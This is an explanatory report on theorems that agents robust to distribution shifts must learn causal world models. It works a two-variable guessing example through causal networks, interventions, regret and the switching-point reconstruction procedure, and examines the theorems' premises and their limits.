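# The assumptions behind theorems that robust agents must learn causal models

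## The theorem and the terms it uses

A causal model describes which parts of a system affect which others. Someone who has one can predict what would happen if part of the system were changed. Past correlations alone are generally not enough for this. Researchers have long supposed that causal knowledge is basic to general intelligence, human or artificial. A narrower question is whether an agent (a doctor, a firm that sets prices, a neural network that labels images) needs such knowledge to cope with changed circumstances. Mathematics can settle that question under stated conditions.

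Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that any agent which does nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions alter the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) includes a similar theorem for agents that pursue many goals.

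As Richens and Everitt point out, the older good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) proves only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the state of the system it controls, and that function could be trivial. The theorem is often mistaken for a proof that any good controller of a system must have a model of it.

The question was still open in 2024 because deep learning systems use many inductive biases, or built-in tendencies towards some solutions over others, and these might have been enough for them to generalise without causal knowledge. Transportability theory, the branch of causal inference that studies when conclusions from one setting hold in another, could not settle the question because it assumes that the agent brings only knowledge of causal structure to the problem.

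### Causal Bayesian networks and interventions

The theorem describes the environment as a causal Bayesian network. This is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to effects, never in a circle, together with a probability table for each variable given its direct causes. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. Its ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on, and its descendants are everything downstream. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete state of the environment:

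P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Vᵢ.

This report uses a small example, the guessing task, throughout. It has two variables, X and Y, each either 0 or 1, and X causes Y. The probabilities are P(X=0) = 0.5, P(Y=0 | X=0) = 0.7 and P(Y=0 | X=1) = 0.1. Without intervention, P(Y=0) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4.

An intervention is a change that comes from outside the network. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, forces a variable to a value. Forcing X to 0 is written do(X=0). To compute its effect, we remove X's own table from the product, set X to 0 and leave the other tables unchanged. Under do(X=0), the probability of Y=0 rises to 0.7. Under do(Y=0), X keeps its even odds because forcing an effect doesn't change its cause.

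The direction of the arrow matters for these calculations, and observation alone does not reveal it. A second network, with the arrow running from Y to X and the tables P(Y=0) = 0.4, P(X=0 | Y=0) = 0.875 and P(X=0 | Y=1) = 0.25, gives the same joint probabilities for X and Y as the first. Their predictions differ under intervention. In the second network, do(X=0) leaves the probability of Y=0 at 0.4.

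More generally, a soft intervention replaces a variable's table with a new one, and it may also give the variable new parents as long as no circle results. That last proviso is awkward for a theorem about learning the graph. An intervention that makes Y depend on X is impossible if Y already causes X, so anyone who lists the permissible soft interventions must know something about the graph beforehand. Richens and Everitt therefore work with local interventions, which make sense on any graph. A local intervention applies a function f to the value of a variable without looking at any other variable:

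P(v | pa; σ) = the sum of P(v′ | pa) over all v′ for which f(v′) = v

Here σ denotes the intervention, which is a hard intervention if f is constant. Shifting a quantity by a fixed amount is also a local intervention, as is negation, which swaps 0 and 1.

A mixture of interventions applies one of several interventions at random, choosing σᵢ with probability pᵢ. The resulting distribution is the average of the distributions that the individual interventions produce, weighted by pᵢ. For example, adding random noise to a variable is a mixture of shifts by different amounts.

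A distribution shift is a change between the data an agent trained on and the conditions it later meets. The theorems treat distribution shifts as interventions. In slides for the conference talk, Richens and Everitt give the example of a medical assistant trained on records of symptoms, treatments and true diagnoses. In those records, people took painkillers when they felt ill. A new user takes them all the time because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. The prescription is an intervention on the painkiller variable, and an assistant that still treats painkillers as a sign of feeling ill may give the wrong advice.

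### Decisions, policies and regret

A causal influence diagram adds two nodes to the network to represent the agent. The decision node D is the agent's choice, and the utility node U is a numerical score that is a function of the values of its parents. The other variables are chance variables and make up the environment. Arrows into D come from the variables the agent can observe before choosing. Richens and Everitt consider only diagrams with one decision and one utility, which already cover standard classification and regression.

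In the guessing task, the agent sees neither X nor Y. It chooses either 0 or 1 as the value of D, and scores 1 if D equals Y and 0 otherwise.

A policy, written π(d | pa_D), gives the probability of each decision for each thing the agent might observe. With nothing to observe, a policy in the guessing task boils down to a single number, the probability of guessing 0. An optimal policy, π*, has the highest expected utility that any policy can reach in that environment. Regret is the shortfall of the agent's policy from this maximum:

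regret = E[U under π*] − E[U under π]

and the letter δ stands for an assumed upper bound on it. The table below works this out for an agent that always guesses 1, whatever has happened to the environment.

| Shift | P(Y=0) | Best guess | Its expected score | Regret of always guessing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| do(X=1) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| do(X=0) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
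| Negate Y | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| do(Y=0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| do(X=0) with probability ¾, do(X=1) with probability ¼ | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.1 |

Always guessing 1 is optimal in the original environment but poor in several shifted ones. An agent that believed in the reversed network, with Y causing X, would do no better under do(X=0), because it would still assign Y=0 a probability of 0.4, guess 1, and incur a regret of 0.4.

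The shift class Σ is the set of shifts under which the agent is supposed to do well. The only fact about the agent that the proof uses is which policy π_σ it adopts under each shift σ in Σ. Richens and Everitt call this map from shifts to policies a policy oracle, and call it δ-optimal if the regret is at most δ under every shift in Σ. The proof does not depend on how the agent arrived at its policies, whether from earlier training or from fresh data after the shift. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which Richens and Everitt co-wrote, defines an agent as such a map.

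A decision is unmediated if no variable downstream of D is also upstream of U, so the decision affects the score only directly. A task is domain dependent if there are two distributions of the environment, both compatible with the diagram, such that no policy is optimal for both. The guessing task meets both conditions because a guess does not change Y, and the best guess changes when the probability of Y=0 crosses one half.

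### The three theorems

Theorem 1 covers the ideal case of zero regret. Let M = (G, P) be a causal influence diagram, with graph G and probabilities P, whose decision is unmediated and whose task is domain dependent. Let Σ contain all mixtures of local interventions on the chance variables. Then for almost all such M, the optimal policies π*_σ(d | pa_D) for all σ in Σ identify G and the joint distribution P over all ancestors of U.

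To identify something here means to determine it uniquely. Someone who knew the utility function and the agent's best choice under every shift could, in principle, draw the correct causal graph and fill in the correct tables (the next section explains how). In the guessing task, they could recover the arrow from X to Y and the numbers 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1 using only a list of guesses.

The parameters of the diagram are the entries in its probability tables and the values of its utility function. "Almost all" means that the theorem can fail only on a set of parameters of measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from any smooth distribution have zero probability of being an exception.

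The conclusion covers only the ancestors of the utility U. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever Y is 1, but the agent cannot see the lamp and the lamp has no effect on the score. Then the lamp is not an ancestor of U, and an agent could be perfectly robust while knowing nothing about it. If the agent can see the lamp before guessing, there is a path from the lamp through the decision to the score, so the lamp is an ancestor of U and the theorem covers it.

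Even with that limit, the result is stronger than one might expect. Optimal policies depend only on how a single quantity, expected utility, responds to interventions, yet they determine every causal relation among the ancestors of utility, including relations between variables the agent never observes.

Theorem 2 replaces perfect policies with good ones. Under the same conditions on M and Σ, let the agent's policies satisfy

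E[U under π_σ] ≥ E[U under π*_σ] − δ for every σ in Σ.

These policies then identify an approximate causal model M′ = (P′, G′), whose tables satisfy

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ) for every variable Vᵢ.

The error bound γ is zero when the regret bound δ is zero, and it grows roughly linearly in δ as long as δ is small compared with the best achievable expected utility. The recovered graph G′ may lack arrows that represent weak causal influences in the true graph, but it contains no false arrows. For example, if changing X moved the probability of Y=0 only from 0.41 to 0.39, the arrow from X to Y could be missing from a model recovered from an agent with a regret bound of 0.05.

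Theorem 3 is the converse. Given a causally sufficient network, which includes every common cause of its variables, one can find an optimal policy for every soft intervention and any utility function that depends on those variables. Given an approximate model whose table entries are off by at most a small ε, one can find policies whose regret grows linearly in ε. In both cases, one uses the model to compute each decision's expected utility after the intervention and chooses the decision with the highest. The result for exact networks was well known before 2024.

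Theorems 2 and 3 together make low regret under local shifts equivalent to having an approximate causal model. Richens and Everitt call the agent's shift-dependent policy informationally equivalent to an approximation of M that becomes exact as δ goes to zero. In the theorem, "learned" means that the causal model can be computed from the agent's choices across shifts.

The converse, Theorem 3, is also broader than the first two theorems. They assume local interventions and one utility function, whereas its conclusion covers all soft interventions and any utility function over the variables in the model. So if an agent guesses Y perfectly under every local shift, its guesses contain the information needed to guess X as well.

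Richens and Everitt illustrate Theorem 2 with a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients to see what works. To keep assessing patients' risks accurately after this and every other such change, the doctor must know, at least approximately, how the relevant diseases and symptoms are causally related. The same is true of a medical AI system that can do this.

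### The premises

The doctor is told what has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes this feature of the theorem more formally, with the agent as a mapping from a known index of the task or domain to policies. This feature is one of eight premises behind Theorems 1 and 2.

1. The shift class: the agent does well under all mixtures of local interventions on the chance variables, and also when some of its inputs are hidden.
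2. Knowledge of the shift: the agent's policy can depend on which shift has occurred.
3. Low regret: the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift in the class, and δ is small (zero for Theorem 1).
4. Known and fixed utility: the utility function is available to whoever reconstructs the model, and no shift alters it.
5. Unmediated decision: the decision affects utility directly and through no other variable.
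6. Domain dependence: no single policy is optimal for every distribution of the environment.
7. "Almost all" environments: the conclusion may fail for a set of parameters of measure zero.
8. The variables: they are finite in number and in their possible values, their causal graph has no circles, and they include all common causes.

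## How an agent's choices reveal a causal model

The proof of Theorem 1 gives a procedure for rebuilding the causal model from the agent's choices. An investigator needs a list of the environment's variables and their possible values, the utility function, and the agent's policy under any shift in the class, but does not need to observe the variables themselves. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who decides whether to prescribe pain relief when there are two diseases that doctors can cure but cannot observe directly. The drug's benefit depends on which diseases a patient has, so curing one of them throughout the population can change the doctor's best decision. The investigator can use these changes in the doctor's decisions to work out how common the diseases are and whether one causes the other.

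A single choice carries little information. If the agent guesses 0 under do(X=0), the investigator learns only that Y=0 has a probability of at least one half under that intervention. To get the exact probability, the investigator in the proof mixes do(X=0) with a second intervention whose consequences are already known, and looks for the proportion at which the agent changes its decision.

### The switching point

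Let σ be the shift the investigator wants to study, and let d₁ be the agent's decision under σ. For now, suppose the agent sees nothing before it decides.

The investigator picks a second intervention, σ′, which sets every chance variable to a fixed value and under which d₁ is not the best decision. Because σ′ leaves nothing to chance, the utility function alone determines how good each decision is under it. Let d₂ be the best decision under σ′. Domain dependence guarantees that such a σ′ exists, because it rules out d₁ being best on average under every distribution of environment states, as it would be if it were best in every state.

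Next, the investigator mixes the two interventions, applying σ with probability q and σ′ with probability 1 − q. The agent knows q but not which of the two interventions has occurred. The expected score of a decision d is then

q × E[U | d; σ] + (1 − q) × U(d, x′)

where x′ stands for the values that σ′ gives to the variables that affect utility. As q rises from 0 to 1, the expected score of each decision follows a straight line. The agent starts at d₂ and ends at d₁. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the agent never returns to d₂ after leaving it. If there are more than two decisions, the agent may pass through others on the way, so let d₃ be whichever decision it adopts when it leaves d₂. At the switching point, q_crit, these two decisions have the same expected score:

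q_crit × Q + (1 − q_crit) × Δ = 0

Here Q is the expected score of d₂ minus that of d₃ under σ, which the investigator doesn't know. Δ is the same difference under σ′, which the investigator does know. Rearranging gives

Q = Δ × (1 − 1/q_crit)

In the guessing task, take σ to be do(X=0). The agent guesses 0. The investigator therefore chooses do(Y=1) as σ′, because it makes a guess of 1 score 1 and a guess of 0 score nothing. (Strictly, σ′ forces X as well, but X no longer matters once Y has a forced value.) In the mixture, guessing 0 has an expected score of 0.7q, and guessing 1 has an expected score of 0.3q + (1 − q), or 1 − 0.7q. The two are equal at q = 5/7, about 0.714. Below that point the agent guesses 1, and above it the agent guesses 0. (Appendix B of the 2024 paper, a simplified version of the proof, has this order reversed. The full proof has it right.)

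The investigator doesn't know the 0.7 and observes only the switch at 5/7. Since Δ is 1, the formula gives Q = 1 − 7/5 = −0.4. So under do(X=0), guessing 1 is worse than guessing 0 by 0.4.

The agent's choice under σ alone shows only which decision is better, and it would be the same if the gap between the two decisions were ten times smaller. Mixing in σ′, where the gap is exactly 1, makes it possible to calculate the size of the gap under σ. At the switching point, the two weighted gaps are equal, so 5/7 × 0.4 = 2/7 × 1. If the outcome of σ′ were uncertain too, the switching point would give only the ratio of two unknown quantities.

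Richens and Everitt's algorithm locates the switch by drawing random values of q between 0 and 1 and counting how often the agent chooses a decision that is best under σ′. In the example, this happens in about 71.4% of draws, and the estimate of the switch's location converges to the exact value as the number of draws grows. Because there is only one switch, repeatedly halving the interval would also locate it, to within a millionth after about twenty queries.

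### Where the switching argument uses the premises

The argument so far requires the shift class to include mixtures, because otherwise there would be no q to vary. It also requires the agent to know which mixture it faces. The agent sees neither variable in the guessing task, so only this knowledge could make its guess depend on q.

An agent with zero regret must switch at the point set by the true probabilities. Suppose an agent wrongly believed that Y=0 has a probability of 0.6 under do(X=0). It would switch at q = 5/6 instead of 5/7, and the investigator would recover its false belief. But for every q between 5/7 and 5/6, the agent would guess 1 when 0 was the better guess, with a regret of up to 1/6. If the premise allows some regret, the agent can switch a little early or late, which makes the recovered probabilities slightly wrong.

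A related result in decision theory, *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024), derives a causal model from a person's preferences between interventions. If these preferences satisfy certain axioms, one can construct a causal model, a probability distribution over outside factors, and a utility function such that the person prefers one intervention to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The paper also describes when the causal model is unique. Its method derives the utility function, which Richens and Everitt take as given, but the causal model it recovers is the person's own view of the world, which may be wrong.

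Assuming that the decision is unmediated reduces the number of unknowns. A guess does not change Y, so the same probability, 0.7, determines the expected scores of both guesses. If guessing 0 could alter Y, the probability of Y=0 could depend on the guess, and a single switching point could not determine both probabilities. Ceriscioli and Mohan needed a different argument for such cases.

Finally, the proof assumes that the agent has only one best decision under σ. A tie would require the environment's parameters to satisfy a particular polynomial equation, and the solutions of any non-trivial polynomial equation have measure zero. This is one reason the theorem includes the words "almost all". In the guessing task, the tie under do(X=0) occurs only if P(Y=0 | X=0) is exactly 0.5.

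### From score differences to arrows

The investigator can now use the score difference to calculate p, the probability of Y=0 under do(X=0). Guessing 1 scores one point less than guessing 0 if Y is 0, and one point more if Y is 1. The average difference is therefore −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p. The investigator found this difference to be −0.4, so p = 0.7, which is the correct entry in Y's table.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, work through the same example and also get 5/7 and 0.7. They define the utility as "D AND Y", but their calculation is correct only if the utility is "D equals Y", the definition used here. With AND, the agent scores only when D and Y are both 1, so choosing 1 is never worse than choosing 0. It could then choose 1 under every shift without regret, and there would be no switch to observe.

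The investigator now repeats the procedure with do(X=1). The agent guesses 1, so the second intervention should be do(Y=0), under which guessing 0 scores one point more. In the mixture, guessing 0 has an expected score of 0.1q + (1 − q) and guessing 1 has an expected score of 0.9q, so the agent switches at q = 5/9. The expected score of guessing 0 minus that of guessing 1 is therefore 1 − 9/5 = −0.8 under do(X=1). Setting p − (1 − p) equal to −0.8 gives p = 0.1.

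Forcing X to different values changes the probability of Y=0 from 0.7 to 0.1, so X causes Y. In the reversed network from the previous section, where Y causes X, an optimal agent would guess 1 under both do(X=0) and do(X=1). The agent would switch its guess at 5/6 when either shift was mixed with do(Y=0), so the investigator would conclude that no arrow runs from X to Y.

With only two variables, any effect of X on Y must be direct, but with more, the investigator has to separate direct causes from indirect ones. Suppose a third variable, W, causes X and affects Y only through X. Changing W changes the probability of Y, but there is no arrow from W to Y. The proof separates direct from indirect causes with leave-one-out interventions, which force every variable except the one under study, here Y. Changing W while holding X at 0 has no effect on Y, but changing X while holding W fixed does,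 so X is a parent of Y and W is not.

Under a leave-one-out intervention, the probabilities of the remaining variable are the row of its table that corresponds to the forced values of its parents. Going through all combinations of forced values yields every row and shows which variables affect the remaining one, so the investigator doesn't need to know the parents in advance. This step assumes faithfulness, meaning that every arrow is reflected in a dependence between variables, which holds for almost all parameter values. It also assumes that the list of variables is complete, since the investigator cannot hold fixed a common cause that is missing from the list.

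The procedure can be long because it covers every combination of values. In a network of ten binary variables, the table for one variable may require as many as 512 switching points, one for each combination of the other nine variables' values.

### Working back from utility

The investigator starts with the variables in the utility function, because these affect the score directly. In the guessing task, the only such variable is Y. After finding Y's table and its parent X, the investigator moves on to X.

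To study X, the investigator leaves free X and the variables on a path from X to utility, and forces all the others. A strict leave-one-out intervention would also force Y, so X could no longer affect utility and the agent's choices would contain no information about X. Leaving the path variables free still forces every cause of X, because those variables are effects of X, and in a graph without cycles an effect of X cannot also be one of its causes.

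In the guessing task, Y is on the path and there are no other variables, so σ is simply the original environment with no shift. The agent guesses 1 there. Mixed with do(Y=0), the switch comes at 5/6, which means that guessing 0 is worse than guessing 1 by 0.2. From the table for Y, the investigator can also calculate this difference for each value of X. When X is 0, guessing 0 is better by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. When X is 1, it is worse by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If r is the unknown probability that X is 0, then

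0.4r − 0.8(1 − r) = −0.2

and r = 0.5. The investigator now has the whole model.

| Shift σ | Agent's guess under σ | Mixed with | Switch at q = | Other guess is worse by | Recovered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(X=0) | 0 | do(Y=1) | 5/7 | 0.4 | P(Y=0 given X=0) = 0.7 |
| do(X=1) | 1 | do(Y=0) | 5/9 | 0.8 | P(Y=0 given X=1) = 0.1 |
| None | 1 | do(Y=0) | 5/6 | 0.2 | P(X=0) = 0.5 |

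The general step has the same form. Suppose the investigator has recovered the tables of all the variables on a path from some variable C to utility, but not the table of C itself. Let β(c) be the expected score difference between the two decisions when C has the value c. The investigator can calculate β from the utility function and the tables already recovered. If C has two possible values, c′ and c″, the difference under σ is a weighted average of β(c′) and β(c″), and solving for the weight gives

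P(c′ | pa) = (Q − β(c″)) / (β(c′) − β(c″))

where pa stands for the forced values of C's parents.

If C has more than two values, this equation contains several unknowns. The investigator therefore adds a local intervention on C that leaves c′ as it is and turns every other value into c″. For a disease that can be absent, mild or severe, the intervention might keep "absent" and turn "mild" into "severe". The only remaining unknown is then the probability that the disease is absent. The investigator repeats the step with other values to fill in the rest of the table. Forcing C to a single value would not work because it would erase the probabilities the investigator wants to find.

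The formula is undefined if β(c′) = β(c″), because the denominator is then zero. In the guessing task, this happens only if P(Y=0 | X=0) = P(Y=0 | X=1), which would mean that X has no effect on Y. In larger networks, a variable could affect the distribution of outcomes without changing the expected score, but only if the parameters satisfied another polynomial equation. The qualifier "almost all" excludes this case too.

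The search moves from C to its parents, then to their parents, and so on. Ceriscioli and Mohan turn this into an explicit algorithm that works outwards from the parents of utility. The investigator can also enter causes that are already known, which shortens the search.

### What the agent can see

So far the agent has decided without seeing anything. If it has inputs, the investigator hides (masks) them while recovering the variables that affect utility other than through the agent's decision. Otherwise the mixing would not work, because an agent that could see Y would not have to weigh do(X=0) against do(Y=1). It could copy Y whichever of the two had occurred. It would never make a mistake, and the investigator could not infer the 0.7 from its choices.

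Richens and Everitt count masking, which means hiding an input from the agent, as a local intervention. A LessWrong post, *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, disputes this. Setting an input to a constant would stop the agent from learning its real value, but it would also affect everything else the variable causes. Masking leaves the environment unchanged and removes only the arrow from the input to the agent's decision. This objection seems right. If so, performing well with hidden inputs is a separate requirement from performing well under local interventions.

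Some variables affect the score only because the agent sees them, so the investigator has to leave one input visible to study them. Suppose the lamp from the previous section is faulty and lights up only 80% of the time when Y is 1. To measure its reliability, the investigator mixes two interventions. With probability q, the investigator sets Y to 1 and lets the lamp work as usual. With probability 1 − q, the investigator sets Y to 0 and turns the lamp on.

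The agent sees the lamp on through the first intervention with probability 0.8q and through the second with probability 1 − q. When the lamp is on, the agent guesses 1 if the first probability is larger and 0 if the second is larger, so it switches at q = 5/9. The formula gives a difference of 1 − 9/5 = −0.8. Here Q is the score difference multiplied by the probability of the observation under σ. Guessing 0 when Y is 1 loses exactly one point, so the 0.8 must be the probability that the lamp lights up. The investigator can then repeat the test with Y forced to 0 to complete the lamp's table, and move on to any other causes of what the agent sees.

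## Robustness to every local intervention

The investigator's procedure works only if the agent does well under every shift the investigator might try. The first premise of Theorems 1 and 2 is therefore that the shift class Σ contains all mixtures of local interventions on the chance variables. In both theorems, "robust" means robust to every shift in this class, which is much larger than its short definition suggests.

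### Why the interventions are local

A smaller shift class makes the theorem stronger, because more agents satisfy the premise. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* notes that the class would ideally be small but still large enough to prove something interesting.

If the theorem assumed robustness to all soft interventions, it would assume part of what it is meant to prove, because which soft interventions are possible depends on the graph, as the first section explained. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent's policy may not be well defined for an impossible shift. In the guessing task, a list of the soft interventions that the agent can handle would include "Y copies X" and leave out "X copies Y", so anyone who read the list would know which way the arrow points without observing any of the agent's choices.

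A list of local interventions gives nothing away, because it is the same for every possible graph.

### What the class contains

A variable with two values has four local interventions: leave it alone, negate it, force it to 0, or force it to 1. The investigator can intervene on every variable at once, so the guessing task has 4 × 4 = 16 joint interventions. The table gives the probability of Y=0 under each.

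| | Leave Y alone | Negate Y | Force Y to 0 | Force Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave X alone | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Negate X | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Force X to 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Force X to 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

An agent with zero regret must guess 0 wherever the entry is above 0.5 and guess 1 wherever it is below. (Negating X makes no difference here because X is equally likely to be 0 or 1.)

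The class includes shifts in every chance variable, even those the agent cannot observe, such as X and Y. Richens and Everitt consider a variable that affects the score but does not influence anything the agent sees. A shift in this variable can still change which decision is best, so a robust agent has to respond to it.

The class also includes masking, which means hiding any combination of the agent's inputs. An agent with ten inputs must do well with each of the 1,024 subsets. The LessWrong post disputes whether masking is a local intervention, but still describes the requirement as fairly reasonable if someone knows what the inputs are and controls what the agent reads.

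Finally, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, use a matrix to describe random shifts in a single variable. (A POMDP is a model of decisions over time in which the agent sees only part of the state.) Each row of the matrix gives the probabilities that one old value becomes each possible new value. Every such matrix is equivalent to some mixture of local interventions. In their example, a variable is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and the shift turns every 3 into a 1 or a 2 with equal probability. This is the same as an even mixture of two local interventions, one that turns 3 into 1 and one that turns 3 into 2.

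Mixtures of joint interventions can do more than this, because they can coordinate changes to several variables. For example, the investigator could force X and Y both to 0 half the time and both to 1 the other half. Richens and Everitt observe that such mixtures can produce any probability distribution over the chance variables. The investigator forces all the variables into each joint state with the probability that the distribution assigns to that state.

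So the agent must have low regret whatever the distribution of its environment. But when every intervention in a mixture forces every variable, none of the environment's original probability tables remain, and the agent can choose well using only the stated proportions and the utility function. It needs knowledge of the environment only when a variable that affects utility is left free, as Y is under do(X=0).

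### How large the class is

N binary variables have 4^N joint local interventions, which is about 1.1 trillion for 20 variables. A variable with m values has m^m local interventions, so a single variable with ten values has ten billion. Including mixtures of these interventions makes the class infinite.

Later work has kept the requirement. Friedl and colleagues call an agent "robustly capable" only if its policy is optimal under any distributional shift.

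Some readers have found the assumptions limiting. The fuller version of this objection, in the LessWrong summary, is that a broader class of shifts requires the agent to already handle more environments, which makes it less like a real agent. A co-author of the 2024 paper replied in the comments, but only to a separate criticism, that the agent's policy depends directly on which shift has occurred. In the paper, Richens and Everitt list the large class as a limitation, and they expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full model.

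The objection is partly right, but a robust agent is still possible when the class of shifts is large, because the agent doesn't have to learn a separate response to each shift. Suppose an environment has 20 binary variables, none with more than three parents. Its probability tables contain at most 20 × 8 = 160 independent numbers. An agent that knew the graph and these numbers could work out the best decision for each of the 1.1 trillion joint interventions, and for any mixture of them.

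The size of the class is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to show that a particular agent satisfies the premise, because it is impossible to test the agent on every shift. One could argue from a sample of shifts or from how the agent works inside, but if the argument is that the agent contains a good causal model, the theorem adds nothing, because that is already its conclusion.

### What the proof uses

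The proof needs far fewer shifts than the theorem assumes. If the variables are binary, the investigator only leaves them alone or forces them, and never negates them. For variables with more values, the investigator also merges values, as in the example of the mild and severe disease. The investigator hides either all the inputs or all but one, so with ten inputs the proof uses at most 11 of the 1,024 possible selections.

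For a variable that affects utility directly, the proof needs 2^(N−1) switching points, one for each setting of the other N − 1 variables. For a variable k arrows away from utility, it needs only 2^(N−k), because the variables on the path between them are not held fixed.

The total is therefore at most N × 2^(N−1), which is about 10.5 million for 20 variables. It reaches this maximum when every variable affects utility directly. If the variables form a single chain leading to utility, the total is 2^N − 1, or about one million for 20 variables. The guessing task is a chain of two variables, so it needs three settings.

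| Binary variables | Joint local interventions (4^N) | Most settings the proof needs (N × 2^(N−1)) | Settings for a single chain (2^N − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 5,120 | 1,023 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | about 10.5 million | about 1 million |

Richens and Everitt tested a simplified version of the procedure on simulated environments with two hidden binary variables, both of which affect utility. In this case it needs only four settings: X forced to 0 or 1, and Y forced to 0 or 1. With 20 variables, if each switching point takes 20 queries to locate, the maximum is about 210 million queries.

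Most of this effort goes into finding the graph. If no variable had more than three parents, an investigator who already knew the graph would need at most one switching point for each of the 160 numbers in the tables.

The first premise is therefore stronger than necessary. The same proof would work for an agent that did well only under the settings described here, each mixed with fully forced states. But the number of settings would still at least double with each added variable. A later section covers agents that are robust to much smaller classes of interventions.

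### Shifts outside the class

Some changes to how an environment works are not local interventions, even when they affect only one variable. Suppose the lamp from the earlier example lights up 80% of the time when Y is 1 and never when Y is 0. Repairing it so that it always lights up when Y is 1 strengthens the link between Y and the lamp. A local intervention can't do this because it changes the lamp's output without using the value of Y. It could turn the lamp on some of the times it fails to light when Y is 1, but it would also turn it on at times when Y is 0.

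The arithmetic is easy to check for the effect of X on Y. Let a be the probability that a random shift in Y leaves a 0 as it is, and b the probability that it turns a 1 into a 0. Then

P(Y=0 | x; σ) = b + (a − b) × P(Y=0 | x)

In the original environment, changing X from 1 to 0 raises the probability of Y=0 by 0.6. After the shift, the difference is 0.6 × (a − b). Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the shift can weaken, remove or reverse the effect of X, but cannot make it larger than 0.6. Ceriscioli and Mohan state that a shift of this kind can turn any conditional distribution into any other, but their proof fills the matrix with the target probabilities, which may differ between X=0 and X=1. A shift that used a different matrix for each value of X would depend on X, so it would not be local.

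Richens and Everitt exclude four other kinds of change:

- selection bias, where some cases are more likely than others to reach the agent
- changes to the set of variables
- changes to the agent's decision, such as a new option
- changes to the utility function, which a later section discusses.

Selection bias is the most interesting of these because it can look like an intervention. Suppose a filter keeps every round of the guessing task in which Y is 0, but only half of those in which Y is 1. In the remaining rounds, the probability of Y=0 is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.57, so the best guess changes from 1 to 0. The probability of X=0 also rises, from 0.5 to about 0.61, which no intervention on Y could do because Y does not cause X.

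This exclusion is consistent with the observation that mixtures can produce any distribution. A mixture of the four fully forced states of X and Y can reproduce the filtered distribution exactly, but the agent would receive the final probabilities as part of the mixture's description. An agent that knows only the filter's rule has to calculate them from what it already knows about X and Y.

That calculation does not require causal knowledge. The original network and the reversed one, in which Y causes X, assign the same joint probabilities to X and Y, so they also give the same distribution after filtering. An agent could respond perfectly to every known filter and still have the causal direction wrong.

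New variables and values raise a different difficulty. *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings* (2025) studies systems that have to recognise which action someone has performed on an object, and distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a compositional shift, the test pairs familiar kinds of object with actions in new ways. For example, a system that has seen boxes opened and doors closed might have to recognise a box being closed. Joint local interventions can produce such a case by setting both the object and the action. In a systematic shift, the test uses kinds of object that never appeared in training. A local intervention can only turn one listed value into another, so it can't introduce a kind of object that is not on the list. The investigator could list the new kind from the start, but the agent would then have to know how objects it has never encountered behave.

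A new option can also change what the agent needs to know. If the guessing task gained a third option, "pass", that always scored 0.65, the agent would have to know whether its better guess was right more than 65% of the time. The theorem does not cover shifts that add options. An agent with an accurate causal model could still work out when to pass if it knew the score for passing.

Richens and Everitt respond to worries about these exclusions by saying they require only that the agent can handle at least the shifts in the class, and do not assume that every shift it meets is an intervention. This is logically sound, because an agent that copes with all mixtures of local interventions and also with selection bias still satisfies the premise, so it must still have learned the causal model.

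The reply doesn't address an agent that faces the excluded shifts but rarely or never faces the included ones. If filters are the only changes an agent faces, it can have zero regret in every environment it encounters without knowing which way the causal arrow points. The theorem doesn't apply to such an agent.

Even where shifts do resemble interventions, the class includes many that are unlikely to occur. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a delivery rover that learned in cities with temperate weather and then moves to a place where friction, visibility or mechanical stress is different. A causal model can naturally represent each of these changes as an intervention. But the class also contains joint interventions that make the road icy while giving it the friction of dry asphalt. A rover could do very well in every real city without being able to handle such combinations. The proof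 relies on them because it separates direct from indirect causes by independently setting variables that normally change together.

### Who chooses the variables

The investigator chooses the list of chance variables, which has been taken as given so far. The list must be causally sufficient, meaning that it includes every common cause of the variables on it.

Suppose a hidden variable Z is 1 with probability 0.6, and X and Y both copy Z. Neither X nor Y affects the other. The agent can see X before it guesses Y, so its best policy is to guess the value of X, which always scores 1. Suppose also that the investigator's list contains only X and Y. Forcing X leaves the probability of Y=1 at 0.6, and forcing Y leaves the probability of X=1 at 0.6. The procedure therefore finds no arrow in either direction, and the model recovered from the agent treats X and Y as independent. According to this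 model, seeing X is useless and the agent should always guess 1, for an expected score of 0.6. This contradicts the agent's behaviour in the original environment, where it guesses the value of X.

Adding Z to the list solves the problem, because forcing Z changes both X and Y. But the agent must then also do well under shifts in Z, and each extra binary variable multiplies the number of joint interventions by four.

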